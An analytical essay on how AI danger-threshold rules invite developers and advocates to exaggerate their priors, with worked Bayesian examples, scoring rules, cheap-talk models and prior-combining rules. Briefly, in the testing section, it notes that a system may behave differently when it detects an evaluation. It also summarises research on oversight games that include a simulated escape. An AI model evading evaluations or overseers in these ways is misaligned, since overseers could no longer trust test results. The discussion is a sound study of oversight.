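# Exaggerated priors in decisions about AI danger: how threshold rules invite them and what can resist them

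## How a danger threshold depends on the prior that goes into it

A danger threshold is a rule for deciding whether a developer may release an AI system. A decision-maker, such as a regulator or a company's own safety board, estimates the probability that the system is dangerous and restricts the system if that probability is too high. Many proposed AI risk thresholds work roughly this way. The estimate draws on evidence about the system, mostly from tests, and on a *prior*, the probability that someone assigns to danger before considering that evidence.

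The prior matters a great deal for AI, because the catastrophes people fear most have no track record from which to estimate a frequency. The decision-maker therefore has to ask experts, who often want a particular answer. A developer gains if the system goes on sale, while an advocate of restriction has campaigned to keep it off the market. Each party has a *held prior*, the probability it actually believes, and a *stated prior*, the one it reports. When the stated prior goes straight into the rule, both parties have a reason to exaggerate. The problem is to design a rule that uses what these people know without rewarding them for distorting it.

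### The threshold formula

The arithmetic is simplest in odds. The odds of danger are the probability of danger divided by the probability of safety, so a probability of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 0.25. When the probability is very small, the odds are almost equal to it.

Evidence enters through the *likelihood ratio*: how many times likelier a test result is if the system is dangerous than if it is safe. Suppose that 90 of every 100 safe systems would pass a certain test, and so would 9 of every 100 dangerous ones. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1. Bayes' theorem gives the *posterior* odds, meaning the odds after the test:

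posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A probability alone does not settle what to do, since the two possible mistakes differ in cost. Write p for the posterior probability of danger. Permitting the system carries an expected loss of p times the cost of permitting a dangerous system. Restricting it carries an expected loss of (1 − p) times the cost of restricting a safe one. The decision-maker should restrict when the first loss exceeds the second. Dividing both sides by (1 − p), and by the cost of restricting a safe system, turns this condition into

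restrict if posterior odds × cost ratio > 1

where the *cost ratio* is the cost of permitting a dangerous system divided by the cost of restricting a safe one. Each cost here is the extra cost of the wrong choice over the right one. Putting in the posterior odds from Bayes' theorem gives the full rule:

restrict if prior odds × likelihood ratio × cost ratio > 1

The *critical prior* is the prior at which this product equals 1. As a probability, it is 1/(1 + likelihood ratio × cost ratio). With no test, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the critical prior is 1/(1 + cost ratio).

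Medicine has used this form of rule for half a century. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, an article on malaria care in rural Burkina Faso, credits Pauker and Kassirer with introducing it in 1975. Their rule sets how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) gives this threshold as 1/(1 + r), where r is the cost of under-treating divided by the cost of over-treating. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same rule to AI, so that a system should be deployed only if the posterior odds of elevated risk are no greater than one divided by the cost ratio.

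Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, show that the threshold formula fails when doctors define a disease by the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent, because the outcome then counts once in the probability and again in the loss. The same mistake is easy to make with AI. If "dangerous" means that the system has some capability, the loss from permitting it should already allow for the chance that nobody misuses that capability. A party that also lowers its prior because of that chance counts it twice. So the decision-maker has to define "dangerous" before asking anyone for a probability.

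### Five parties and one test

If permitting a dangerous system is 999 times as bad as restricting a safe one, the critical prior with no test is 1/1,000, or 0.001. If the system passes a test and the clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.1, the critical prior rises to 1/(1 + 99.9), or about 0.0099.

Two developers, an academic and two advocates of restriction have views on this system. The middle columns of the table give the product that the rule compares with 1.

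| Party | Held prior | Product before the test | Product after the clean test | Choice after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 0.001 | 1.0 | 0.1 | permit |
| Second developer | 0.004 | 4.0 | 0.4 | permit |
| Academic | 0.006 | 6.0 | 0.6 | permit |
| First advocate | 0.03 | 30.9 | 3.1 | restrict |
| Second advocate | 0.10 | 111 | 11.1 | restrict |

Before the test, the first developer is exactly indifferent and the other four would restrict. The clean result changes the second developer's answer and the academic's, but both advocates would restrict whatever the result. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, describe a "test-treatment" threshold in medicine, above which the doctor should treat without testing. If the test itself costs nothing, that threshold here is the same 0.0099, so anyone who can get a higher prior into the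 rule can make this test irrelevant to the decision.

Readers who find 999 arbitrary can use the rule in reverse, starting with the probability and working out what cost ratio would justify acting. Nixon and colleagues recommend this when costs are hard to pin down. They describe a woman with bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and a 6% chance of developing them. Antibiotics make sense only if under-treating her is at least 16 times as bad as over-treating her, and they judge that it is not. In the AI example, after the clean test, the second advocate should favour restriction at any cost ratio above 90, and the academic only at a ratio above about 1,660. People who seem to disagree about costs may therefore disagree about priors, and vice versa.

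The rule assumes that each party can give a single probability. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that ignorance about AI calls for other tools. A decision-maker can also use a set of admissible probabilities, known as a credal set.

### What a false prior is worth

The rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, so dividing the stated prior odds by ten exactly cancels evidence of danger with a likelihood ratio of ten.

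Suppose the test had gone badly, with a result ten times more likely from a dangerous system than from a safe one. With the prior the second developer actually holds, 0.004, the product is about 40, and even this developer believes the system should stay off the market. If the rule uses only the prior this developer states, stating 0.0004 brings the product back to 4, its value before the test. Stating 0.0001 brings it just below 1, and the system is released. Most listeners would take both 0.004 and 0.0001 to mean "very unlikely".

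Exaggeration works just as well in the other direction. After a second, independent clean test, the first advocate's actual prior of 0.03 would give a product of 0.3, so the decision would be to permit. If the advocate states a prior of 0.24 instead, that cancels the effect of the second test and restores the restriction.

Evidence that strong is hard to get. Kaur compares a model that produces harmful output at a given rate with one that does so at half that rate, and calculates how many test prompts must all produce no harmful output to shift the odds tenfold towards safety. It takes 458 prompts at a rate of 1%, 4,602 at 0.1% and 46,049 at 0.01%. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520. At the 0.1% rate, getting no harmful output on all 520 has a likelihood ratio of only 0.77, which barely changes the odds. Skilled attackers can provide stronger evidence than a fixed list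 of prompts. If a campaign of attacks would succeed against 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones, a single failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of about 0.11, close to that of the clean test in the example. But evaluators have to establish the 90% figure on a model known to have the dangerous capability, and it is too high if the system under test behaves differently when it detects an evaluation.

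The prior also determines how much testing the rule requires. Under Kaur's formula, with a harm rate of 0.1% and a cost ratio of 999, the five parties would need to see clean runs of very different lengths before permitting the system. The first developer needs no testing, so a developer can avoid the whole testing programme by arguing the prior down to 0.001. The second developer needs about 2,800 prompts, the academic about 3,600, and the two advocates about 6,900 and 9,400.

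### Paying for an honest number

A decision-maker can try to bring the stated prior back to the held one by paying for accuracy, but the payment has to have the right form. Suppose a forecaster receives the probability that she gave to whatever then happened. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) works through the case of a forecaster who gives sun 70%, cloud 20% and rain 10%: she expects 0.54 from an honest report and 0.70 from declaring sun certain, so exaggeration pays. A *proper scoring rule* is a payment, based on the report and the outcome, that is highest in expectation when the report is honest. The best known is the quadratic score, which Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised at the US Weather Bureau to stop forecasters from "playing the system". Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast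 evaluation*, credit the first clear statement of the general idea to John McCarthy, who is better known for the programming language Lisp. As a payment, the quadratic score is 1 − (y − q)², where q is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For someone who believes the probability is p,

expected payment = p × [1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p) × [1 − q²]

= 1 − p(1 − p) − (p − q)²

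The report q appears only in the last term, which reduces the expected payment unless q equals p. The check assumes that the outcome eventually becomes known and that the forecaster cares only about the payment.

### Three reasons why stated priors differ

Two parties may state very different priors because they simply disagree, because one has come to believe what suits it, or because one is misreporting what it believes. The stated priors look the same in all three cases, but each calls for a different remedy.

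Honest people can disagree enormously about AI danger, and paying them to report honestly would not close that kind of gap. Robert Aumann proved that rational agents cannot disagree if they start from identical priors and have common knowledge of each other's conclusions, but *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice. In the study reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 people concerned about it spent eight weeks trying to find the source of their disagreement. The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains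 little of the gap. The final medians differ by a factor of about 200 in odds, compared with 111 between the most distant parties in the running example. The study asked about a century of AI rather than a single system, but it suggests that the example's spread is not far-fetched.

Motivated belief is harder to detect, because people state the prior they hold, and that prior is itself distorted. The cleanest evidence comes from a study of debaters. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) surveyed 473 competitors at four international debating tournaments, where organisers randomly assigned debaters to a side and gave them 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the speeches, the researchers asked how likely certain relevant facts were to be true and how often each side would win in the parallel debates, and paid for accuracy using a version of the quadratic score. Debaters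 had already shifted towards their assigned side by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Hearing the opposing arguments for an hour did not noticeably undo the shift, and raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros had no statistically significant effect. People who have spent years building a system, or campaigning against one, may well have shifted further than these students did in 15 minutes, though the experiment cannot show how far.

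When people deliberately misstate their priors, paying them for accuracy can bring what they say closer to what they believe. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013) found in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* that small payments for correct answers and for admitting ignorance sharply narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans on factual questions. Some respondents had been misstating their beliefs to support their party. How much of the gap this explains is disputed. PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (2020) reports later work by Erik Peterson and a co-author which suggests that a good deal of it reflects sincere belief.

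Forecasts for large construction projects offer a closer parallel to a developer's prior, since the person making the forecast usually wants the project approved. In *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009) distinguish planners who fool themselves from planners who set out to fool others, though they concede that the two are often hard to tell apart in practice. They cite a study of the stated causes of inaccurate traffic forecasts in 234 rail and road projects. "Deliberately slanted forecasts" were a main cause in 25% of the rail projects and none of the road projects. Road builders get more practice, which should make their forecasts better, but that doesn't explain why only rail forecasts were slanted on purpose. Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute the difference to funding. Rail projects typically compete for discretionary grants,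 so an optimistic forecast can win money, whereas road money usually comes as a block grant that doesn't depend on any single forecast.

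## Working out who gains from a low or a high stated prior

Rail planners slanted their forecasts when a grant depended on them. A decision-maker can therefore check who would gain from misstating a prior before anyone states one. An *incentive audit* does this systematically by listing who reports, what each reporter gains from each decision, whether the report can change the decision, and what the reporter would lose by making a false report. The audit can't show that anyone is lying, only where someone would gain from lying.

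### Carrying out the audit

The list of reporters should include people as well as organisations, because a developer's official estimate may pass through a safety team, executives and lawyers whose interests differ. It should also include whoever chooses the experts, since picking five people with low priors is as effective as persuading five people to lower theirs. Noting what each party knows also helps. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, observe that companies know their systems' capabilities and how people use them, while regulators have intelligence about malicious actors and society's weak points. A regulator that must rely on the developer's account of capabilities can still estimate the rest itself.

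The next step is to express each reporter's gains as its own cost ratio. In the running example, the decision-maker's cost ratio is 999. A developer keeps the revenue from a release but bears only part of the harm if the system is dangerous. If it bears a hundredth of that harm, its cost ratio is 9.99. An advocate who gives the lost benefits of a safe system a hundredth of the weight that the decision-maker does has a cost ratio of 99,900. These fractions are invented, and a real audit could only guess at them, but rough guesses are enough to show where the parties' interests differ. Each party now has its own critical prior, which changes with the evidence. The table uses the same tenfold test results as before.

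| Evidence | Decision-maker's critical prior | Developer's | Advocate's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad result | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.000001 |
| No test | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.00001 |
| One clean result | 0.0099 | 0.50 | 0.0001 |
| Two clean results | 0.091 | 0.91 | 0.001 |

If the rule uses only one party's stated prior, that party gains by misstating it only when its held prior lies between its own critical prior and the decision-maker's. Outside that range, both want the same decision, and an honest report produces it. After one clean result, the second developer's held prior of 0.004 is below both critical priors, and the first advocate's 0.03 is above both, so neither has a reason to lie. After a bad result, the developer's 0.004 lies between the critical priors of 0.0001 and 0.0099, so the developer gains by understating it. After two clean results, the advocate's 0.03 lies between the critical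 priors of 0.001 and 0.091, so the advocate gains by overstating it.

Asking for priors before the test doesn't stop a developer from understating its own. The developer can state 0.00009 to protect itself against a bad result, and it loses nothing if the result is clean. Asking after the test is worse, because the developer can then work out exactly how far it needs to understate its prior.

Whether a stated prior can change the decision depends on the rule's other inputs. The audit can check this by varying one party's number across everything it might state while holding the others fixed. If the rule averaged the five held priors in the running example, the average would be 0.028, and neither developer could bring it below 0.0099 even by stating zero. A developer in that position would do better to lobby for a different rule. The check should also cover smaller decisions, such as how much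 testing the rule requires, because a prior that can't change the final decision may still save a company months of work.

The expected cost of a false report is the chance of detection times the penalty. If permission is worth $1 billion to a developer and an investigator would catch a false report one time in a hundred, the penalty has to exceed $100 billion to make lying unprofitable. Detection is difficult because the prior someone actually holds exists only in their head, although an old memo can contradict the one they state. Supervisors do catch banks that understate their risks, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed a risk claim by the developer Anthropic. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most earlier theory into models where speakers can withhold verifiable information but can't lie about it, and models where they can say anything.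 Unlike a developer's prior, its test logs are close to verifiable information.

### Why costless statements carry only coarse information

Economists use the term *cheap talk* for statements that cost nothing to make, bind nobody and cannot be verified. Some cheap talk is uninformative, as in an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture's example of a firm that asks job applicants how good they are and gets the same answer from everyone. But *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that an interested party can still convey a range in which the true value lies, as long as its interests don't diverge too far from the listener's.

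A simple version of their model shows why. A regulator sets the strictness of a system's safeguards on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer knows the right level, m, but the regulator knows only that m is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. The regulator wants strictness m, while the developer wants m − b, where b measures the conflict between them. Each loses the square of the distance between the actual strictness and the strictness it wants.

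Suppose that b is 0.1 and the regulator believes whatever the developer reports. A developer who knows that m is 0.6 will report 0.5. If the regulator expects this and adds 0.1 to every report, the developer will subtract 0.2, and so on. The regulator can't rely on any precise report, because whenever it would act on small differences between reports, the developer gains by reporting a little lower than the regulator expects.

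Now let the developer send only one of two messages, "low" or "high", with the boundary at some level a. On hearing "low", the regulator knows only that m lies between 0 and a, so the best choice is the midpoint, a/2. On hearing "high", it chooses (1 + a)/2. For the developer to use the messages honestly, it must be indifferent between them exactly at the boundary. The strictness it wants there, a − b, must lie halfway between the regulator's two responses:

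a − b = ½ × [a/2 + (1 + a)/2]

which gives

a = ½ + 2b

With b at 0.1, the boundary is 0.7, and the regulator responds to "low" with 0.35 and to "high" with 0.85. A developer just below the boundary prefers 0.35 and one just above it prefers 0.85, so neither wants to send the wrong message. Because of the conflict, "low" covers 70% of the scale and "high" only 30%, so the regulator learns more from a developer's warning than from its reassurance.

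With more than two messages, the same indifference condition makes each interval 4b narrower than the one below it. N intervals fit on the scale only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. At most seven intervals fit when b is 0.01, three when it is 0.05 and two when it is 0.1. When b is 0.25 or more, the developer can convey nothing.

Crawford and Sobel proved that communication takes this form under much more general assumptions. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies incorrect statements in the proof and supplies a correct version, but the theorem still holds. The intervals are also the best case, because there is always another equilibrium in which the regulator ignores the developer and the developer, knowing this, says nothing useful.

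A rule that can only permit or restrict leaves even less room for an informative report, since the developer cares only whether its number gets it permission. After one clean result, the developer in the table wants permission at any prior below 0.50. A regulator that hears 0.002 from this developer learns only that the held prior is below 0.50, which doesn't help it decide whether that prior is below 0.0099. The advocate's high number likewise shows only that the held prior is above 0.0001. The model assumes a single conversation with a single reporter, but a reporter who expects to come back next year has more to lose by misstating its prior.

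### Where AI rules already invite low numbers

Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI distinguish risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A *risk threshold* limits how likely a given harm may be, while a *capability threshold* names something a system can do that calls for extra safeguards. They see an advantage in risk thresholds, which stop a company from deciding after the fact that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. But when the limit is fixed in advance, companies are tempted to adjust the estimate instead, and Koessler and colleagues warn that they may produce artificially low ones. AI risk estimates leave plenty of room for this because they depend so much on modelling and judgement.

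They suggest that regulators check the estimates or require companies to involve more assessors, including outside ones. Another suggestion is to divide a risk into steps and ask different people about each. For a biological attack, separate assessors might estimate the added risk at the stages of ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. This makes it harder for any one assessor to see which number would change the decision. But it works badly if all five assessors share the developer's interest. If the overall estimate is the product of five probabilities and each assessor gives half the true probability, the result is 32 times too low, even though no single answer looks outrageous.

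Their main advice is that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them, at least until estimates become more reliable. Crossing a threshold might oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run further evaluations. This lowers the gain from a false report, because a company that stays under the threshold avoids some scrutiny rather than a ban. Companies still have some reason to distort the estimate as long as it has any influence. The approach also gives regulators more discretion, so they have to resist more lobbying.

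Experts share the worry about conflicts of interest. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 people from government, industry, academia and civil society to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and 166 took part. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds averaged 1.54, second only to the statement that outside actors should be able to verify thresholds, at 1.56. The statement that companies may downplay risks to stay below risk thresholds averaged 1.44. About 118 people rated the statements about conflicts and downplaying.

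Those scores need careful reading because it is easy to agree that something "can" or "may" happen. The statement about downplaying also covers both intentional and unintentional cases, so it mixes lying with motivated belief. The questionnaire had no matching statement about advocates overstating risks. The experts agreed about the temptation much more than about how to respond to it, and their average score on whether a risk threshold should form part of a strict decision rule was 0.00.

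A proposal by Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, would make the developer's number more important. According to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), he wants companies to calculate the probability that they will lose control of a superintelligent system, and hopes that a consensus among them would create the political will for global safety rules. He calls this probability the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton, who reportedly approved the first nuclear test after calculating the odds of a runaway reaction. Tegmark himself puts the probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat at 90%. The audit should also cover him, since he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023.

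Publishing a calculation shows outsiders a company's assumptions, which announcing confidence does not, but the company still chooses those assumptions. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, the paper in which Tegmark and his students define the constant, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to thwart an opponent. They used the results to estimate how often a chain of overseers would succeed against a much stronger system. At one fixed gap in ability, the success rate was 51.7% for a debate and 9.4% for a simulated escape. The odds of failure differ by a factor of ten, as much as a clean test shifts the odds in the running example. A company that could pick its game would pick the debate, even though a judge who guesses gets half of the debates right. The nuclear precedent is also uncertain. Engels and colleagues, who call the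 Compton story apocryphal, give his limit as 3 in 100,000, whereas The Guardian gives 1 in 3 million, about 90 times smaller.

For now, company policies and laws mostly don't call for a probability of catastrophe. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies that twelve companies had published by December 2025. Nine contain capability thresholds. xAI and Magic put unusual weight on quantitative benchmarks, but a benchmark score isn't a probability of catastrophe. Neither the code of practice under the EU's AI Act nor California's Senate Bill 53 requires a probability. The code calls for risk tiers defined in terms of capabilities and lets signatories add risk estimates. The bill requires large developers to explain how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

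Thresholds stated in words instead of numbers leave the same temptation. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns systems that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of mass destruction. Someone has to decide how much help is significant and whether the test results show it. A person who thinks catastrophe very unlikely will tend to set the bar higher, so the prior still affects the outcome, but outsiders cannot see it in the policy. An audit of such a policy should treat these judgements as reports and ask who makes them.

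### Developers who sound the alarm

People at AI developers often state high numbers in public, although so far the developer has wanted a low number and the advocate a high one. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and Elon Musk, who runs a rival developer, has gone as high as 20%. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

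Cal Newport, who writes about technology, quotes Samuel Marks of Anthropic as saying that more senior employees are generally more concerned about AI danger. One might expect the opposite, since senior staff presumably own more of the company and so have more reason to give low numbers. Marks's remark is one insider's impression, not a survey. Not all developers give high numbers. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* quotes Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, as calling doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

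Some of the conflict with the simple picture disappears once we separate the events. The threshold rule concerns one system, whereas these statements concern all of AI over years. Engels and colleagues give a formula that connects the two. If each occasion carries a probability p of losing control, the chance of keeping control through n occasions is (1 − p)ⁿ. A 10% chance of disaster spread evenly over 50 releases is about 0.002 per release, which is between the two developers' held priors in the running example. The risk is probably not spread evenly. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger considers current risks low and is worried about future systems. A developer can therefore say 10% on television and 0.002 to a regulator without contradicting itself.

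A company may want permission for its own next system and tighter rules for the whole industry, so its interests can also differ between the two statements. An established developer can afford a long testing programme that would ruin a start-up, so a high general prior may protect its position. Some observers suspected a different commercial motive behind Hubinger's statement, which came weeks before a stock market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Axios reports that people widely described the statement as either a communications blunder or "fear marketing".

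Neither reading is easy to rule out. If alarm hurts the company, Hubinger spoke against its interest, and under the cheap-talk model his statement deserves attention, just as the regulator learns more from "high" than from "low". His words should carry less weight if alarm helps the company. Anyone using the model must first know whether alarm helps or hurts the speaker, and the audit often can't establish that for general statements about AI. In the 2025 survey, private-sector participants were less supportive than the others of making companies notify an independent public body when a system exceeds a capability threshold, with an average of 0.50 against 1.33. That fits the simple picture better than the idea that industry as a whole wants more oversight, although the private-sector group extended well beyond frontier developers.

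Advocates who want influence next year may have reason to state a lower prior than the one they hold. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put the probability of doom at 99.99%. If an advocate entered that as the prior for a single system, it would take seven clean tests like the one in the running example to bring the product below 1. A decision-maker might reasonably stop listening to someone whose recommendation stays the same after six strong tests. Stating a lower prior need not change the decision. In the running example, if the second advocate's number alone decided the case after one clean result, this advocate could state 0.02 instead of 0.10 and the system would still stay off the market.

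### Comparing what a party says in different settings

The most useful comparison is between the probability a party states when a threshold decision depends on it and the probability it states when none does. Both estimates must concern the same event over the same period and rest on the same evidence. If a developer's internal survey gives 0.004 for a particular system and its licence application gives 0.0004, the tenfold drop needs an explanation.

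There is no good example of such a pair for AI yet, because the rules don't require anyone to state the number. The closest evidence is about tone. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports a claim by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, that executives soften their wording in the press and express more fear in private. If so, the estimates given in public are already on the low side. But this is one person's account, and a leader might speak more calmly in public to avoid causing panic.

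People also have motives for what they say when no threshold is at stake. Executives speak to investors, recruits and politicians, and campaigners speak to donors. It can help to consider what a speaker gave up to make a statement. Coxon gave up a job to issue his warning, which makes it unlikely that he was just saying what suited him, but a sincere warning can still be wrong. Geoffrey Hinton, who has himself given a figure of 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess.

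### Extreme numbers

An extreme prior is evidence of exaggeration only to the extent that exaggerators are more likely than honest people to state one, so distrusting whoever gives the most extreme number is a poor substitute for the audit. Suppose that 30 of every 100 honest advocates and 45 of every 100 exaggerating ones state a prior of at least 0.10. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a listener who began with even odds that a given advocate was exaggerating should move only to 60%. Honest people do hold extreme views. The two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study stayed far apart even though no decision depended on their answers.

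How far a party exaggerates depends on the rule. If the rule averages the stated priors, every increase moves the average further, so a party has reason to go as far as it dares. If one party's number decides the case, that party only needs to state a number just past the decision-maker's critical prior. After two clean results the critical prior is 0.091, so the first advocate, who holds 0.03, can get the system restricted by stating 0.095. The second advocate, who honestly states 0.10, then looks more extreme than the first.

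## Combining several stated priors into one number

A *combining rule* is the formula that turns several stated priors into the number the decision uses. A regulator can choose from at least four simple ones. The plain mean is the sum of the priors divided by how many there are. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest priors and averages the rest. The median is the middle prior. The log-odds average takes the mean of the logarithms of the parties' odds and converts it back into a probability. With five parties, multiplying the five odds together and taking the fifth root gives the same combined odds.

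### Honest reports

Suppose all five parties in the running example state the priors they hold. After the clean test, the system stays off the market if the combined prior is above about 0.0099.

| Combining rule | Combined prior | Product after the clean test | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.0282 | 2.90 | restrict |
| Trimmed mean | 0.0133 | 1.35 | restrict |
| Log-odds average | 0.0096 | 0.96 | permit |
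| Median | 0.006 | 0.60 | permit |

Every row uses the same opinions, but two of the rules lead to restricting the system and two lead to permitting it. The plain mean is highest because the second advocate's 0.10 makes up about 70% of it. On the log-odds scale, a drop from 0.01 to 0.001 is about as large as a rise from 0.01 to 0.1, so low reports affect the result as strongly as high ones.

The log-odds average also lets the regulator combine either the priors before the test or the posteriors after it, with the same final result, if the parties agree on the likelihood ratio. This works because the test then multiplies everyone's odds by the same number. The same is true of the median of an odd number of reports. The order matters a little with the plain mean, where combining after the test gives a product of 3.04 instead of 2.90. That difference could change the decision in a close case,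 so a rule that uses the mean should fix the order in advance.

### The scale decides whose exaggeration pays

Under a plain mean, developers can lower the result very little by understating their priors, but an advocate can raise it a lot by overstating theirs. Even if both developers and the academic state zero, the mean falls only from 0.0282 to 0.026, and the system is still restricted. A single report of 0.05 from an advocate keeps the system off the market even if the other four parties state zero. After a second clean test, the critical prior is 0.091 and the mean of the honest priors would permit the system, but the second advocate alone could reverse that by stating 0.42. The statistician Francis Galton complained in 1907 that averaging gives cranks voting power "in proportion to their crankiness" (quoted in Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019, *Trimming extreme opinions in preference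 aggregation*).

The log-odds average reverses the advantage. If the first developer states one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the combined prior falls from 0.0096 to about 0.0006. The second advocate would have to state 0.999993 to bring it back to the critical prior on her own. If both advocates raised their priors equally high, each would have to state about 0.985. Few people would take 0.985 seriously for a system that has just passed its test, but one in a billion can look like ordinary confidence. Stating exactly zero is worse, because it makes the combined prior zero unless someone else states exactly one.

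Even modest exaggeration can decide a case this close. The first advocate could turn the log-odds result from permission into restriction by stating 0.036 instead of 0.03, and either developer could undo this with an equally small change in its own odds. The choice of scale determines who can move the result with a small exaggeration, but somebody can on either scale, so a regulator can't avoid the problem by finding a fairer scale.

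### Dropping the extreme reports

Trimming is meant to guard against absurd reports by discarding the highest and lowest before averaging the rest. Figure skating uses it, and so did LIBOR, for many years the main benchmark for lending between banks, which discarded the highest and lowest quarters of the rates that banks submitted. But a discarded report can still affect the trimmed mean by changing which other reports are kept. When the second advocate states 1, the rule discards her report and keeps the first advocate's.

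Louis and colleagues worked out what happens when everyone takes advantage of this. In their model, each party has an *ideal point*, the number it most wants the combining rule to produce, whatever it believes. Preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that if two results lie on the same side of a party's ideal point, the party prefers the closer one. An odd number n of parties each state a number between 0 and 1, and the rule drops the ω highest and ω lowest reports and averages the rest.

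They look for a *strong equilibrium*, a set of reports from which no group of parties could all gain by changing their reports together. The usual test, that no single party could gain by changing its report alone, rules out very little here. If all five parties state 0.7, no party can move a trimmed mean alone, so these reports would count as an equilibrium even if nobody wanted the result.

If x₁ to xₙ are the ideal points, every strong equilibrium gives

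result = median(x₁, …, xₙ, κ₁, …, κₙ₋₁)

κⱼ = (j − ω)/(n − 2ω), or 0 if this is negative and 1 if it is above 1

Each κⱼ is the result the rule would give if j parties stated 1 and all the others stated 0. For five parties, the four values are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 under the plain mean. They are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 when the rule drops the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest, and 0, 0, 1 and 1 under the median.

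In the running example, suppose each party wants the combined prior to equal the prior it holds. The table gives one set of equilibrium reports for each rule.

| Rule | First developer | Second developer | Academic | First advocate | Second advocate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| One dropped at each end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Median | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.006 |

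Under the plain mean, the second advocate gets the combined number she wants. The other four all want a lower one, but they can't state a prior below zero, and she can raise the mean as far as 0.2 by herself. Even the first advocate, who thinks the system is too dangerous to release, states zero to try to lower the mean. Under the trimmed mean, which drops one report at each end, the first advocate controls the result, and under the median the academic does. The trimmed mean still restricts the system after one clean result, as it did with honest reports, but the combined prior rises from 0.0133 to 0.03.

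A plain mean benefits the person closest to the middle of the scale, who is the person with the highest number when the probability is small. *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation* (Renault and Trannoy, 2011) finds that in large groups, strategic voting shifts the result by at most about 0.21 when the average ideal point is one half. When the average is below a quarter, the shift can exceed the gap between the mean and the median, because everyone who wants a result near the middle of the scale is then on the same side. This happens in the running example, where strategic reports move the mean by 0.072 and the gap between the honest mean and median is only 0.022.

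Renault and Trannoy also give an example from outside the laboratory. French firms pay a training tax and may divide it among teaching institutions as they like, which is mathematically the same as voting under a weighted mean. A firm typically gives the whole tax to one institution, and small firms are particularly likely to.

### Evidence on trimming

Louis and colleagues tested their theorem on 135 students at the University of Cyprus, with 45 using each rule. In each of about 80 rounds, a computer put the students into new groups of five and gave every student a different starting point between 1 and 100. Each group then chose a destination by combining its members' votes, and each student earned 100 points minus the distance between the destination and their own starting point. Everyone could see the others' starting points and watch the votes change until time ran out.

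| Average distance, in points out of 100 | Plain mean | One dropped at each end | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result from the theorem's prediction | 4.63 | 6.30 | 2.30 |
| Result from what honest votes would give | 8.45 | 9.41 | 2.30 |
| Result from the middle student's ideal point | 16.95 | 13.26 | 2.30 |
| Each vote from that voter's ideal point | 20.28 | 19.53 | 12.54 |

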